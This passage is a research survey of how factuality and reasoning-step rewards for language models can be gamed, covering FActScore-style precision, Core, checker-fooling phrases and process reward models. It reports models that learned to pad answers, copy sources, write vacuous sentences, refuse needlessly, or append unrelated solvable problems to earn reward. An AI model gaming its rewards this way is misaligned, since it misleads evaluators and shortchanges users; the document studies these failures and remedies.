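Padding raises F1@20 most while the answer has fewer than twenty supported claims. Adding ten trivial truths raises the score from 0.533 to 0.900. Adding twelve brings the answer to the limit and the score to 0.952, and ten more after that add only about 0.015. The cap therefore leaves little to gain from lengthening an answer further, but twenty trivial truths still get a full score, while a short reply that may have been all the user wanted gets a very low one.

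Song and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, saying that F1@*K* favours longer outputs. They set *K* at the median number of claims in the models' answers to each type of request, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. A concise model therefore loses points if its competitors are wordy. If the other models all added ten claims and *K* rose from 20 to 30, the same answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 would drop from 0.533 to 0.400. Their results include a likely example. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged about 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0 out of 100, while another averaged fewer than 9 and scored 43.5. They attribute the lower score to shorter answers, which reduce recall.

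*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects the fixed *K* because it doesn't reflect how many claims an answer could be expected to contain. It instead reports precision alongside the number of supported claims, as a measure of detail. That number has no cap, so padding would raise it without limit, and the paper adds a separate assessment of helpfulness to catch answers that are correct but irrelevant. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore's F1 as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the checker, and still sets *K* at the median number of supported claims.

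### Obvious and repeated claims

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how far trivial claims could raise these scores. They wrote a few deliberately bad biographies of two kinds. One kind made claims that are true of practically anyone, such as that the subject exists, can breathe and has a name. The other repeated one easy fact in many forms, such as saying in twenty different ways that an actress is Indian. They used these to prompt Mistral 7B, a fairly small language model, to produce many more, and then trained Mistral itself and GPT-2, a much weaker model, to write in the same way. Because the models were trained on examples rather than by reward, the experiment shows how well padded text scores, but not whether a model rewarded for the score would start padding.

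Their remedy, Core, is a program that comes between the splitting and the checking and decides which claims should count. It works in four steps:

1. Someone lists statements that are true of almost any subject of the relevant kind. For biographies these include "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous".
2. A language model estimates how probable each claim in the answer is, given those statements. The claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so an obvious claim with a probability of 0.99 weighs about 0.01 and a specific one with a probability of 0.05 weighs about 3.
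3. Core subtracts a small amount from every weight, which makes the weights of the most obvious claims negative.
4. It keeps the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. It also requires a minimum share of the claims it keeps to follow from the sentences they came from, because splitting programs make mistakes.

The usual checker then works out the precision of the claims that remain. Repetition no longer helps, because two versions of the same fact imply each other and Core can keep only one. If an answer states that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, the splitter may also extract "Michael Collins was a pilot". The longer claim implies the shorter one and weighs more, so Core keeps the longer one. These are the average precisions for biographies, using FActScore's method of splitting and checking:

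| Text | Without Core | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2 scored far above Mistral's ordinary biographies by writing sentences that apply to everybody. It scored badly when it repeated itself instead, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to its lack of knowledge, since a model needs at least one correct fact about someone to repeat. Two other ways of splitting and checking biographies gave similar results. On medical questions, Core reduced the score of Mistral's trivial answers from 83.6% to 4.2%, but it also reduced the score of its ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%.

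In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues damaged good biographies by making about half of the supported claims false, and then added sentences from the models they had trained. With enough filler, the damaged biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals. In one set of tests, this took fewer than ten sentences. When scored with Core, the damaged versions never scored higher than the originals.

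This is strong evidence that factual precision on its own can rank a worthless text above a decent one, but weaker evidence that Core would keep out every kind of junk. Core's weights measure how surprising a claim is, not how much it matters. For example, Core would give a large weight to the claim that a biography's subject once had a particular phone number, because that is highly improbable given only that he was a person. Jiang and colleagues allow for an extra test that removes sentences irrelevant to the request, but someone still has to decide what counts as relevant.

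Core's selection rule also handles disjunctions poorly. Suppose an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a probability of 0.1 given that its subject is a person. Each weighs about 2.3, for a total of 23. Suppose the answer also includes all 45 two-part "or" statements built from these claims. Each has a probability of 0.19 and weighs about 1.66. None of the 45 implies another, so Core can keep them all, for a total of about 75. It can't also keep the original claims, because each implies nine of the disjunctions. The disjunctions have the greater total, so Core would keep them and drop the more informative original claims. If five of the ten claims are true, precision rises from 50% for the original answer to 78%, because 35 of the 45 disjunctions are true.

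Ordinary biographies don't contain such sentences, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test this case. But they say that Core isn't guaranteed to stop every way of inflating a score.

### Phrases with no factual content

So far the checker has judged each claim correctly, and the problem has been in adding up the results. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that a checker's judgement can also be wrong. They studied six automatic methods for judging whether a summary agrees with its source document. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries, and from these chose the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary "entails information in the document". Neither the phrase nor the sentence contains any facts from the document.

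Four of the six methods scored these phrases by themselves more than 0.2 higher, on average, than the real summaries they replaced. Adding the phrases to the end of a summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as having people correct actual mistakes did. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace say they picked for effect, a method called AlignScore gave 0.33 to a sentence about the UK release date of the PlayStation 4. When they added a sentence saying that the summary agreed with the document, the score rose to 0.76.

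They also tried something closer to padding by adding random sentences from the document to a summary that contained an error. The added sentences were accurate but did not fix the error. With most of the methods, adding them raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did.

The most resistant method asked a general language model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate the summary. Its scores hardly changed when Ramprasad and Wallace added the empty phrases, but it sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the document. In about 3% of cases where they altered a document to contradict well-known facts, a summary that was true in reality scored higher than one that agreed with the document. The model made a similar mistake in 0.2% of cases with unaltered documents.

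These results concern summaries, where the checker compares one text with another, and most of the methods were small specialised models. VeriScore and FActScore use language models to check individual claims, so they may be less vulnerable to empty phrases. But they can still correctly count an obvious claim as supported.

### The scores that developers publish

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists several tests with fixed sets of questions. The model answered 70.2% correctly on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. On a deliberately hard test in twelve languages, it was wrong 12.1% of the time and unsure 55.2% of the time, which leaves 32.7% correct.

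A model can't raise these scores by padding its replies, because a longer reply doesn't add a question to the test. It could gain from guessing if readers looked only at the share of correct answers, so it helps that the card for Mythos Preview also gives the share of wrong ones. Jackson, Keating and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 questions and combines both shares into one index that runs from −100 to 100. The index penalises wrong answers and favours abstaining over guessing, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right gets 0.

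OpenAI has also published figures for longer answers. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made incorrect claims 9.6% of the time, against 12.9% for the older GPT-4o, and gave 44% fewer responses with at least one major factual error. If the 9.6% is a share of all the claims in the model's answers, padding could lower it. For example, adding 100 trivial truths to 100 claims that include ten errors cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%. Padding can't lower the number of responses with a major error, because adding trivial truths to a response doesn't remove the error. The 44% drop must have some other cause, such as more accurate answers or shorter ones.

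## What models learn when these scores are the reward

Jiang and colleagues trained their models on padded examples, so their experiment did not test whether a model would start padding if training rewarded the score. Three research groups have since used similar scores as rewards. The scores rose, but some models raised them by copying, writing almost nothing, or adding true statements that had little to do with the question.

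All three groups used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method in the earlier example of four answers. GRPO makes every part of an above-average answer more probable, so it reinforces an empty sentence in that answer as much as the most informative one.

### Precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes how researchers at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, to write long factual answers. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Any other answer gets

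reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μB*,

where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of all claims, both counted by VeriScore. The first term is smoothed precision. The second rewards detail, with a logarithm so that each further fact adds less. Going from 10 supported claims to 20 raises the logarithm by 0.65, but going from 40 to 50 raises it by only 0.22. In the last term, *B* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original Llama, and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers chose *λ* and *μ* to set how much detail and relevance count.

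The researchers added the relevance term after seeing answers like the one an early version of the model gave when they asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that specific details about his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer is precise and detailed, so it scores well on the first two terms, but the user learns almost nothing about Wildes. The researchers also imagine a model that recites the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

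To see what each term did, they trained versions of the model with different combinations. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, a stronger model, preferred the trained model's answer to the original Llama's, so 50% means it preferred each equally often.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
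| None (original Llama) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims and increased the number of supported ones, yet GPT-4o preferred the original answers more often than not. Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate against the original answers fell to 36.9%. The researchers found that these answers contained more general statements, which were true but less relevant to the question. Rewarding precision and relevance instead raised the win rate to 54.4%. With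 all three terms, the win rate was 51.8% when detail had a small weight and 45.7% when that weight was ten times larger.

The win rate depends on more than padding. Language models often miss factual errors in long answers, so a judge may prefer a confident answer full of invented details to a more cautious one. The original Llama's answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York, for example, included the false claim that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. Some of the drop to 43.5% could come from the trained model leaving out inventions like this. This explains the further drop to 36.9% less well, because the number of unsupported claims hardly changed while the number of supported claims rose by more than eight.

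The detail term's share of this further drop is harder to determine. If an answer has 30 supported claims out of 40, one more true claim raises its smoothed precision by 11/(41 × 42), or about 0.0064. With *λ* at 0.01, the detail term adds only 0.01 × ln(32/31), or about 0.0003. Rewarding precision alone therefore already provided nearly all the incentive to add true claims. The table gives one result for each reward and no estimate of how much the results would vary if the training were repeated, so chance may account for some of the difference. The researchers also had no human readers check the answers.

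### What a relevance bonus can prevent

If padding the same answer made the judge prefer the original Llama's answer, the padded answer would lose the relevance bonus of 0.1. When the rest of the reward is only smoothed precision, 25 extra true claims would make up the loss. With a detail weight of 0.01, 23 would be enough, and with a weight of 0.1, only 14. This may be why the win rate fell below 50% again when the researchers gave detail the larger weight.

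The bonus is all or nothing, so once an answer is clearly better than the original Llama's, a few irrelevant sentences don't reduce the bonus unless they change the judge's verdict. The trained model's answer about Bellevue avoids most of the original's invented claims, but it gives the hospital's address twice and mentions that, like many healthcare facilities, the hospital played a critical role in responding to COVID-19.

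A relevance bonus also depends on the judge. During training, the judge was the original Llama, which wrote its own answer and compared it with the trained model's. A model trained this way might learn to match that judge's preferences in particular. GPT-4o also preferred the trained model's answers, which is some evidence against this, but both judges are language models and could share a preference that human readers don't have.

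### Why a share can favour saying less

Meta's researchers warn that rewarding precision alone can lead to short answers with little detail, since one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. But in their comparison, rewarding smoothed precision increased the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. The warning better fits an earlier stage of their training, before GRPO, when they had Llama write ten answers to each question and trained it to imitate the one with the highest ordinary precision. The resulting model averaged 17.5 supported claims, although the new answer format they taught it at the same time may have contributed to the drop.

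Smoothing adds 1 to the denominator, which can reverse a model's incentive to write only its safest claim. Suppose a model could write three claims with probabilities of 0.96, 0.9 and 0.8 of being supported. Without smoothing, its expected precision is (0.96 + 0.9 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.89, if it writes all three, and 0.96 if it writes only the safest. With smoothing, its expected score is 2.66/4, or about 0.67, if it writes all three, and 0.96/2, or 0.48, if it writes only the safest.

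In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions in their own words, using passages of text supplied with each question. The reward was the share of the answer's sentences that a checking program found supported by the passages, without smoothing. An answer consisting of a single supported sentence therefore got the full reward.

One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, was tested on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. Training raised its reward from 87.1% to 98.9% but cut its average answer from 74 words to 14. The proportion of text copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. ASQA also lists short answers that a good reply should include. The model included 45.5% of these before training and 27.6% afterwards.

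Copying was profitable because the checker rarely rejects a sentence taken straight from the passages. Among Qwen's answers before training, the checker rejected 4.2% of copied sentences and 15.3% of those the model had written itself. If *c* is the share of sentences that are copied, the expected reward is

0.847 + *c*(0.958 − 0.847).

An answer with no copied sentences would score about 0.85, and one with only copied sentences about 0.96. A model can gain that difference by copying, without becoming any more reliable in what it writes itself. The gap also appears when people do the checking. In a separate collection of answers, they found errors in 12.2% of the sentences that models had written themselves and in 1.9% of the copied ones.

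Copying isn't always a fault. A lawyer might want the exact wording of a contract, and Pham and colleagues accept that the ordinary reward suits such uses. But these models were told to use their own words, and the reward didn't reflect that instruction.

### Sentences that need no evidence

Pham and colleagues also tested for vacuous sentences by giving the checker the question in place of the passages. A sentence is vacuous if the checker still accepts it. If someone asks when a song came out, "The song was released" is true and supported but adds nothing, because the question already implies it.

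Training on the share did not raise Qwen's vacuous share, which went from 21.5% to 18.1%. This doesn't show that the reward discourages empty sentences, because the vacuous share covers only supported sentences that the model wrote itself. After training, the model mostly copied, and 81% of its answers contained no sentences of its own.

A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, did the opposite under the same reward. Its copying fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, its vacuous share rose from 25.8% to 58.9%, and its answers shrank from 24 words to fewer than 8. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." It earned a reward of 99.8% while including only 0.5% of the listed short answers. A share reward permits both faults in these answers, which are very short and contain almost no information.

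This is the clearest evidence that training by reward can produce junk without any padded examples to imitate. It also shows that a reward doesn't determine which fault will appear. The two models were trained with the same reward and questions, but one came to rely on copying and the other on sentences that could hardly be false.

### Penalties that move the problem

A common defence against reward hacking is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the trained model's probabilities drift too far from those of the original model. Another is to penalise the specific fault. Pham and colleagues tried a KL penalty alone, then added a penalty for copying. They set the copying penalty equal to the gap in support between copied sentences and the model's own, so that copying would no longer raise the reward. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, along with those of their own method,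 sentence-level credit.

| Training | Words | Copied text | Vacuous share | Refusals | Listed answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Share of supported sentences | 14 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Share, with KL penalty | 60 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Share, with KL and copying penalties | 37 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| Sentence-level credit | 81 | 28.6% | 10.9% | 0.2% | 44.9% |

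The KL penalty kept copying near its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the model wrote more vacuous sentences. The copying penalty greatly reduced copying, but refusals rose to 64.5% and the vacuous share to 67.4%. These two figures probably overlap, because the checker can accept a refusal without seeing any passages. The checker must have accepted most refusals as supported, since the average reward was still 92.0%.

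Refusing is sometimes right, because the passages don't always contain the answer. But across all the tests of this version of Qwen and three other models, the passages at least partly answered the question in 47.2% of the refusals under the copying penalty. In those cases, a copied sentence would have been more useful to the user than a refusal.

Penalties don't always have such drastic effects. On the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the copying penalty led to far fewer refusals than on the 9B model, and on the two Llama models it mainly shortened the answers. Still, the results show why it is risky to deal with faults one at a time. A penalty for copying lowers the reward for copying but not for empty sentences or refusals, which can then become the easiest way to get a high score.

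### Credit for each sentence

Pham and colleagues propose changing both what earns credit and how GRPO uses it. A sentence gets no credit if it is copied, if it is vacuous, or if the passages don't support it. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. Any other sentence gets credit according to *p*, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

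credit = 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5, for *p* above 0.5.

A sentence receives much credit only if the checker assigns it a high probability. A probability of 0.6 gives a credit of 0.26, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.85.

The algorithm then compares sentences instead of whole answers. Suppose the model writes two answers to a question, one with sentence credits of 0.9, 0 and 0, and the other with 0.8 and 0.3. The average credit is 0.4, so training makes the sentences with 0.9 and 0.8 more probable and the other three less probable, regardless of which answer they are in. A vacuous sentence no longer becomes more probable because it appears beside a good one, as often happens under ordinary GRPO. Pham and colleagues examined answers from untrained models and found that 58.8% of the vacuous sentences whose probability GRPO would change would become more probable.

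They tested this method on all 20 combinations of four models and five sets of questions. In every combination, a smaller share of the sentences the models wrote themselves contained errors, according to a language model that had no part in training. The median reduction was 38%. The models also wrote more supported sentences of their own (a median increase of 46%), copied less, and wrote fewer vacuous sentences. People who didn't know which model had written each sentence found 24.8% of the trained Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training.

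The improvement in whole answers is less clear. Two language models compared the trained models' answers with the originals, and the trained models' win rates were 51.0% and 49.1%. Human readers were more favourable. They preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, with the rest tied. The added sentences may be accurate but often not what readers most need.

Both exclusions seem to matter. When the researchers removed the test for copying from Qwen's training, copied text rose from an average of 22.2% to 33.3%. When they removed the vacuity test instead, the vacuous share rose from 13.3% to 19.1%, and the error rate on a set of expert-written questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. Scoring sentences separately isn't enough by itself, since a version that did so without either test copied more than the original model in every combination.

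In another variation, they kept the tests but rewarded each answer as a whole for its total credits. The model then wrote slightly more supported sentences, 3.3 per answer instead of 3.0. But its share of vacuous sentences rose from 13.3% to 18.3%, and its error rate rose on four of the five sets of questions. The vacuous sentences added nothing to the total, but training reinforced them as much as the rest of a high-scoring answer.

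The vacuity test doesn't measure importance. Suppose a user asks which lake is the largest entirely in Canada, and the passages mention that Great Bear Lake contains trout. The passages support that claim and the question alone doesn't imply it, so it can earn full credit if the model puts it in its own words. Core, which weights claims by how surprising they are, has the same weakness. The method also doesn't limit how many such sentences an answer may contain.

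The method may also have created a new fault, because it rewards supported sentences but not justified refusals. The trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly declined. On 181 such questions, a language model judge gave the new answers a win rate of only 32.3%. Pham and colleagues suggest combining their method with a reward for refusing when the passages don't contain the answer. They also note that the test for copying can miss a close paraphrase, and that they tried no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

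### A checklist of facts

A reward can also specify in advance which facts an answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Baidu did this for questions that a model must answer without any passages. For each question, the original model wrote eight answers, which the researchers split into claims and checked against Wikipedia. They kept the supported claims, then removed duplicates and unimportant ones. For a model with 14 billion parameters, this last step reduced an average of about 38 supported claims to a checklist of 11.

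One part of the reward is the share of the checklist that an answer covers correctly. An answer that correctly covers six of eleven listed facts gets 6/11 for this part, and adding other truths doesn't change that. Removing unimportant claims from the checklist works like giving them a significance weight of zero, except that someone has to decide separately for each question. The checklist can leave out important facts, because it contains only those that the original model mentioned in at least one of its eight answers.

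Two other parts deal with errors. One is the share of facts the answer gets right, out of the listed facts it addresses. The other is the average of a separate model's scores for how likely each claim in the answer is to be true. The table shows what happened when Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with different combinations of the parts. Recall on LongWiki uses VeriScore's recall formula, with *K* set to 32. The win rates on LongFact and Factory, two other sets of questions, come from comparisons with the original model.

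| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.661 | 0.435 | – | – |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% | 15.3% |
| Both | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% | 65.5% |

When rewarded for truthfulness alone, the model made far fewer errors on LongWiki but provided little more than half as much information. On LongFact, though, its recall rose slightly, from 0.614 to 0.633. When rewarded for checklist coverage alone, it covered more facts but became slightly less precise, because nothing penalised false claims about matters outside the list. Combining the two rewards improved both coverage and precision.

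The average truthfulness score still leaves an incentive to pad. It counts for half of the combined reward, and the two checklist parts count for a quarter each. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims with an average score of 0.7. Adding ten obvious truths that score 0.99 each would raise the average to about 0.80 and the reward by 0.048. Correctly covering one more fact from a checklist of eleven selected as important would raise the reward by about 0.023, so the ten obvious truths would add about as much as two of those facts. Li and colleagues include a small reward for general quality, which may discourage padding.

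### When more facts are an improvement

Rewarding the number of claims doesn't always make answers worse. Li and colleagues trained another version of a 14-billion-parameter model with FActScore as the main reward, and its win rate on LongFact was 29.6%. When they also rewarded the number of claims, the win rate rose to 70.3%. Precision fell slightly, from 0.780 to 0.757, while recall rose from 0.406 to 0.652. But when Meta's researchers rewarded detail as well as precision, their model's win rate fell.

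The judges' instructions may be part of the explanation. The judge at Baidu ranked answers by how factual and comprehensive they were, which favours longer answers, while the one at Meta assessed how well they followed the user's instructions. The starting points also differed. On LongFact, the Baidu model had an average recall of 0.403 before this training, or roughly 26 supported claims out of a target of 64. The original Llama at Meta averaged about 37 on the same kind of question. Extra facts are more likely to be useful when an answer leaves a lot out, so a reward for quantity can correct excessive caution in one model and encourage padding in another.

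A length limit can restrain a reward for quantity only once an answer reaches it. Li and colleagues impose no penalty up to 850 tokens (the pieces of text a model writes). Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily to 1 at 2,048 tokens, so an answer of 1,449 tokens loses 0.5. The model's responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 during training, and the average penalty stayed close to zero. The limit may have stopped them from growing further, but it gave the model no reason to cut a pointless sentence from a shorter answer. It was also the same for every question, so a reply naming the largest lake in Canada could be as long as a history of the country without a penalty.

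## Rewards for correct reasoning steps

Most mathematics problems have a single right answer, so a developer can reward a model just for reaching it, and lines that don't help reach it add no reward. But this reward gives little guidance on long solutions. If a solution goes wrong in the ninth of ten steps, training makes all ten less probable, including the eight that were right.

A process reward model is a second model that scores each step of a worked solution, usually by estimating the probability that the step is correct. To train one, developers need examples of steps labelled right or wrong. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, note that people had to label 800,000 steps by hand to cover just 12,000 problems. A less laborious method is to have a model finish the solution several times from each step. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward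 at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, labelled a step correct if any of eight such attempts reached the right answer.

Labeling a step by whether later attempts succeed can't detect idle steps. If a solution is on the right track, adding "Let us continue" won't stop later attempts from succeeding, so the remark gets the same label as a step that makes progress. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels for whether a step is correct from labels for how likely it is to lead to the right answer, but an idle step can score well on both.

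### Adding up the scores

Suppose a solution has three necessary steps that each score 0.9, for a total of 2.7. If the model adds seven restatements of what it has already shown, each scoring 0.95, the total rises to 9.35, although the final answer is the same. The restatements score higher than the necessary steps because they are less likely to be wrong.

Developers usually combine the step scores with a reward for the final answer, but that may not be enough. Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer 5 points. The three-step solution would then get 7.7 if its answer was right, but ten steps totaling 9.35 would score higher even without reaching an answer.

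Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, on mathematics problems and tested it on the standard MATH set. It solved 24.9% of the test problems before training and 30.6% after training with a reward for correct answers alone. When they added the sum of the step scores to this reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems, and solutions became much longer.

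One solution was supposed to find the tenth term of a sequence. It began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and went on to "Establish formula", which scored 0.96, without giving a formula. Later steps contained only the word "ready" or "nothing". Each still scored slightly more than 0.1, and the whole solution earned more than 146 points. Gao and colleagues describe the fault as repeating correct but unnecessary steps, but "Establish formula" is not a claim, so it can't be correct.

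### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two ways to stop the total from growing with the number of steps. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold *η* from each step's score *r* and replaces any positive result with zero:

clipped score = min(*r* − *η*, 0).

With a threshold of 0.9, steps that score 0.9 and 0.95 both get 0, and a step that scores 0.6 gets −0.3. The three-step solution and the padded one therefore both total 0. A step can lower the total but never raise it, much as a credence can never raise a total Brier score if perfect accuracy counts as zero.

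The second, Delta, subtracts the *next* step's score from each step's score. The last step gets nothing, because the reward for the final answer covers it, and the one before it keeps its full score. For a solution with *K* steps, the total is

(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>) + (*r*<sub>2</sub> − *r*<sub>3</sub>) + … + (*r*<sub>K−2</sub> − *r*<sub>K−1</sub>) + *r*<sub>K−1</sub> = *r*<sub>1</sub>.

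Everything cancels except the first score, so the total can't exceed 1 however long the solution is.

Delta leaves some incentive to write idle steps. The training algorithm evaluates each step by the sum of the rewards from that point onward, which under Delta equals the step's own score plus the reward for the final answer. If a restatement and a needed step would both lead to the right answer, the restatement still scores 0.95 and the needed step 0.9. This 0.05 advantage is small compared with the 5 points for a correct answer, and it no longer grows as the model adds more steps. Applying Clip first removes it, because both scores become 0.

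With both remedies, the small model's accuracy was 31.4%, compared with 30.3% for Clip alone and 30.7% for Delta alone. This is only slightly better than the 30.6% from rewarding correct answers alone. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding the repaired step scores raised accuracy on MATH by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points for five models and lowered it by 0.4 for the sixth. The remedies clearly prevented the collapse, but these results give only modest evidence that step scores improve training.

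### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so adding a restatement can't raise the score. Developers already did this when they used process reward models to choose among finished solutions, since one bad step can ruin an argument. In training, the weakest step and the steps before it each get the weakest step's score, and later steps get 0. If the scores are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the first two steps each get 0.4 and the third gets 0.

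Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems and tested it on five sets of competition-level problems. Before training, its average accuracy was 39.5%. When they used the sum of the step scores as the reward, training collapsed by the 25th round, and accuracy later fell to about 30%. The sum rewarded planning more than solving, because a statement of what to do next is less likely to contain an error than a calculation. In one example, the model listed seven things to do with a trigonometric expression without working out its value.

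With the weakest-step rule, accuracy rose to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding correct final answers alone. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems raised it to 53.3%. Most of that gain comes from one test, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 60% under either reward alone. Combining the two rewards also gave the best average for two other models, by smaller margins.

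The weakest-step rule didn't end reward hacking. In one version, the model wrote its whole solution as a single huge step by leaving out the blank lines that the process reward model used to separate steps. The cause was the baseline, the figure that the algorithm subtracts to measure whether a result is better than usual. For every step in a solution, this version subtracted the average score per step in the model's other answers. If that average is 0.2, a ten-step solution loses 2 points and a one-step solution only 0.2, even if both have the same weakest step. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by using a baseline that didn't depend on the number of steps.

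A different fault appeared whenever training relied on step scores alone. After about 270 rounds, the model began to reply "Thank you" or write nothing. The process reward model scores each step without access to later steps, so it could not detect that a harmless opening remark was the entire solution.

The table compares the rules on the three-step solution, the padded version, and a reply of one harmless remark with a score of 0.99. It leaves out the reward for the final answer. The last row adds up the natural logarithms of the scores, because *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the logarithm of a step's estimated probability of being correct as a possible reward.

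| Rule | Three needed steps | With seven restatements | One harmless remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.70 | 9.35 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.935 | 0.99 |
| Clip (threshold 0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Weakest step | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Sum of logarithms | −0.32 | −0.68 | −0.01 |

Only the sum and the average give padded answers a higher score here. The average, the weakest-step rule and the sum of logarithms all rank the harmless remark above a real solution, but a large enough reward for the right answer would reverse that ranking.

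Checking final answers can also fail to stop padding. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in training another model, Qwen2.5-7B, it began producing long, highly repetitive solutions, which the answer checker accepted because they still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five rounds. Giving such solutions no credit for their answers didn't help much, because the program that detected repetition looked for repeated text, and the model began repeating itself in different words.

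### Splitting steps to raise the average

The sum grows with every step, and padding can still raise the score when the sum is divided by the number of steps. Gao and colleagues tested this on a correct solution that they had padded by hand. With enough repetitions of its last sentence, the padded version had a higher average than the original. It also scored higher when each step carried a fixed penalty.

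Rahman and colleagues found a similar problem in training. Their process reward model marked each step right or wrong and then gave a verdict on the whole solution, without seeing the correct answer. One of their rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B was

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (verdict),

where the verdict is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. Suppose the process reward model accepts a solution but marks two of its ten steps wrong. The reward is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.92. If the model splits the eight good steps into eighteen, the share rises to 18/20 and the reward to 0.96, although the same two errors remain. As with factual precision, the extra items help by diluting errors.

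The number of steps in the model's solutions rose steadily during training. One problem was to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. After 80 rounds, the model solved it in 19 steps. After 270 rounds it took 39, including "First, we need to understand the problem and the notation used." Both solutions reached the correct answer, 70. The longer one mistakenly listed 14 among the numbers greater than 16, then ruled it out for another reason. Even if the process reward model scored that step as wrong, one wrong step in 39 would lower the reward by only about 0.01.

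This reward led to the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared. Rewarding only the verdict led to an average accuracy of 41.1% on three tests. A more complicated method that used the marks for individual steps reached 44.0%, but its solutions kept getting longer unless the researchers added a penalty for steps.

Another reward in the comparison divided each step's credit by the number of steps in its solution, and the algorithm compared individual steps across solutions. A correct step earned 0.1 in a ten-step solution but 1 in a one-step solution. Without a penalty for doing so, the model put everything into one step. Dividing by the number of steps can therefore encourage either too many steps or too few, depending on how the algorithm uses the result.

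Rewarding the verdict alone was safe only if answers had to follow a strict format. Without one, the model attempted the given problem and then added an unrelated problem it could solve. In one case, it answered a question about a woman's walk incorrectly, then multiplied a matrix by −1/2 and received full marks. Accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by allowing exactly one final answer and no text after it.

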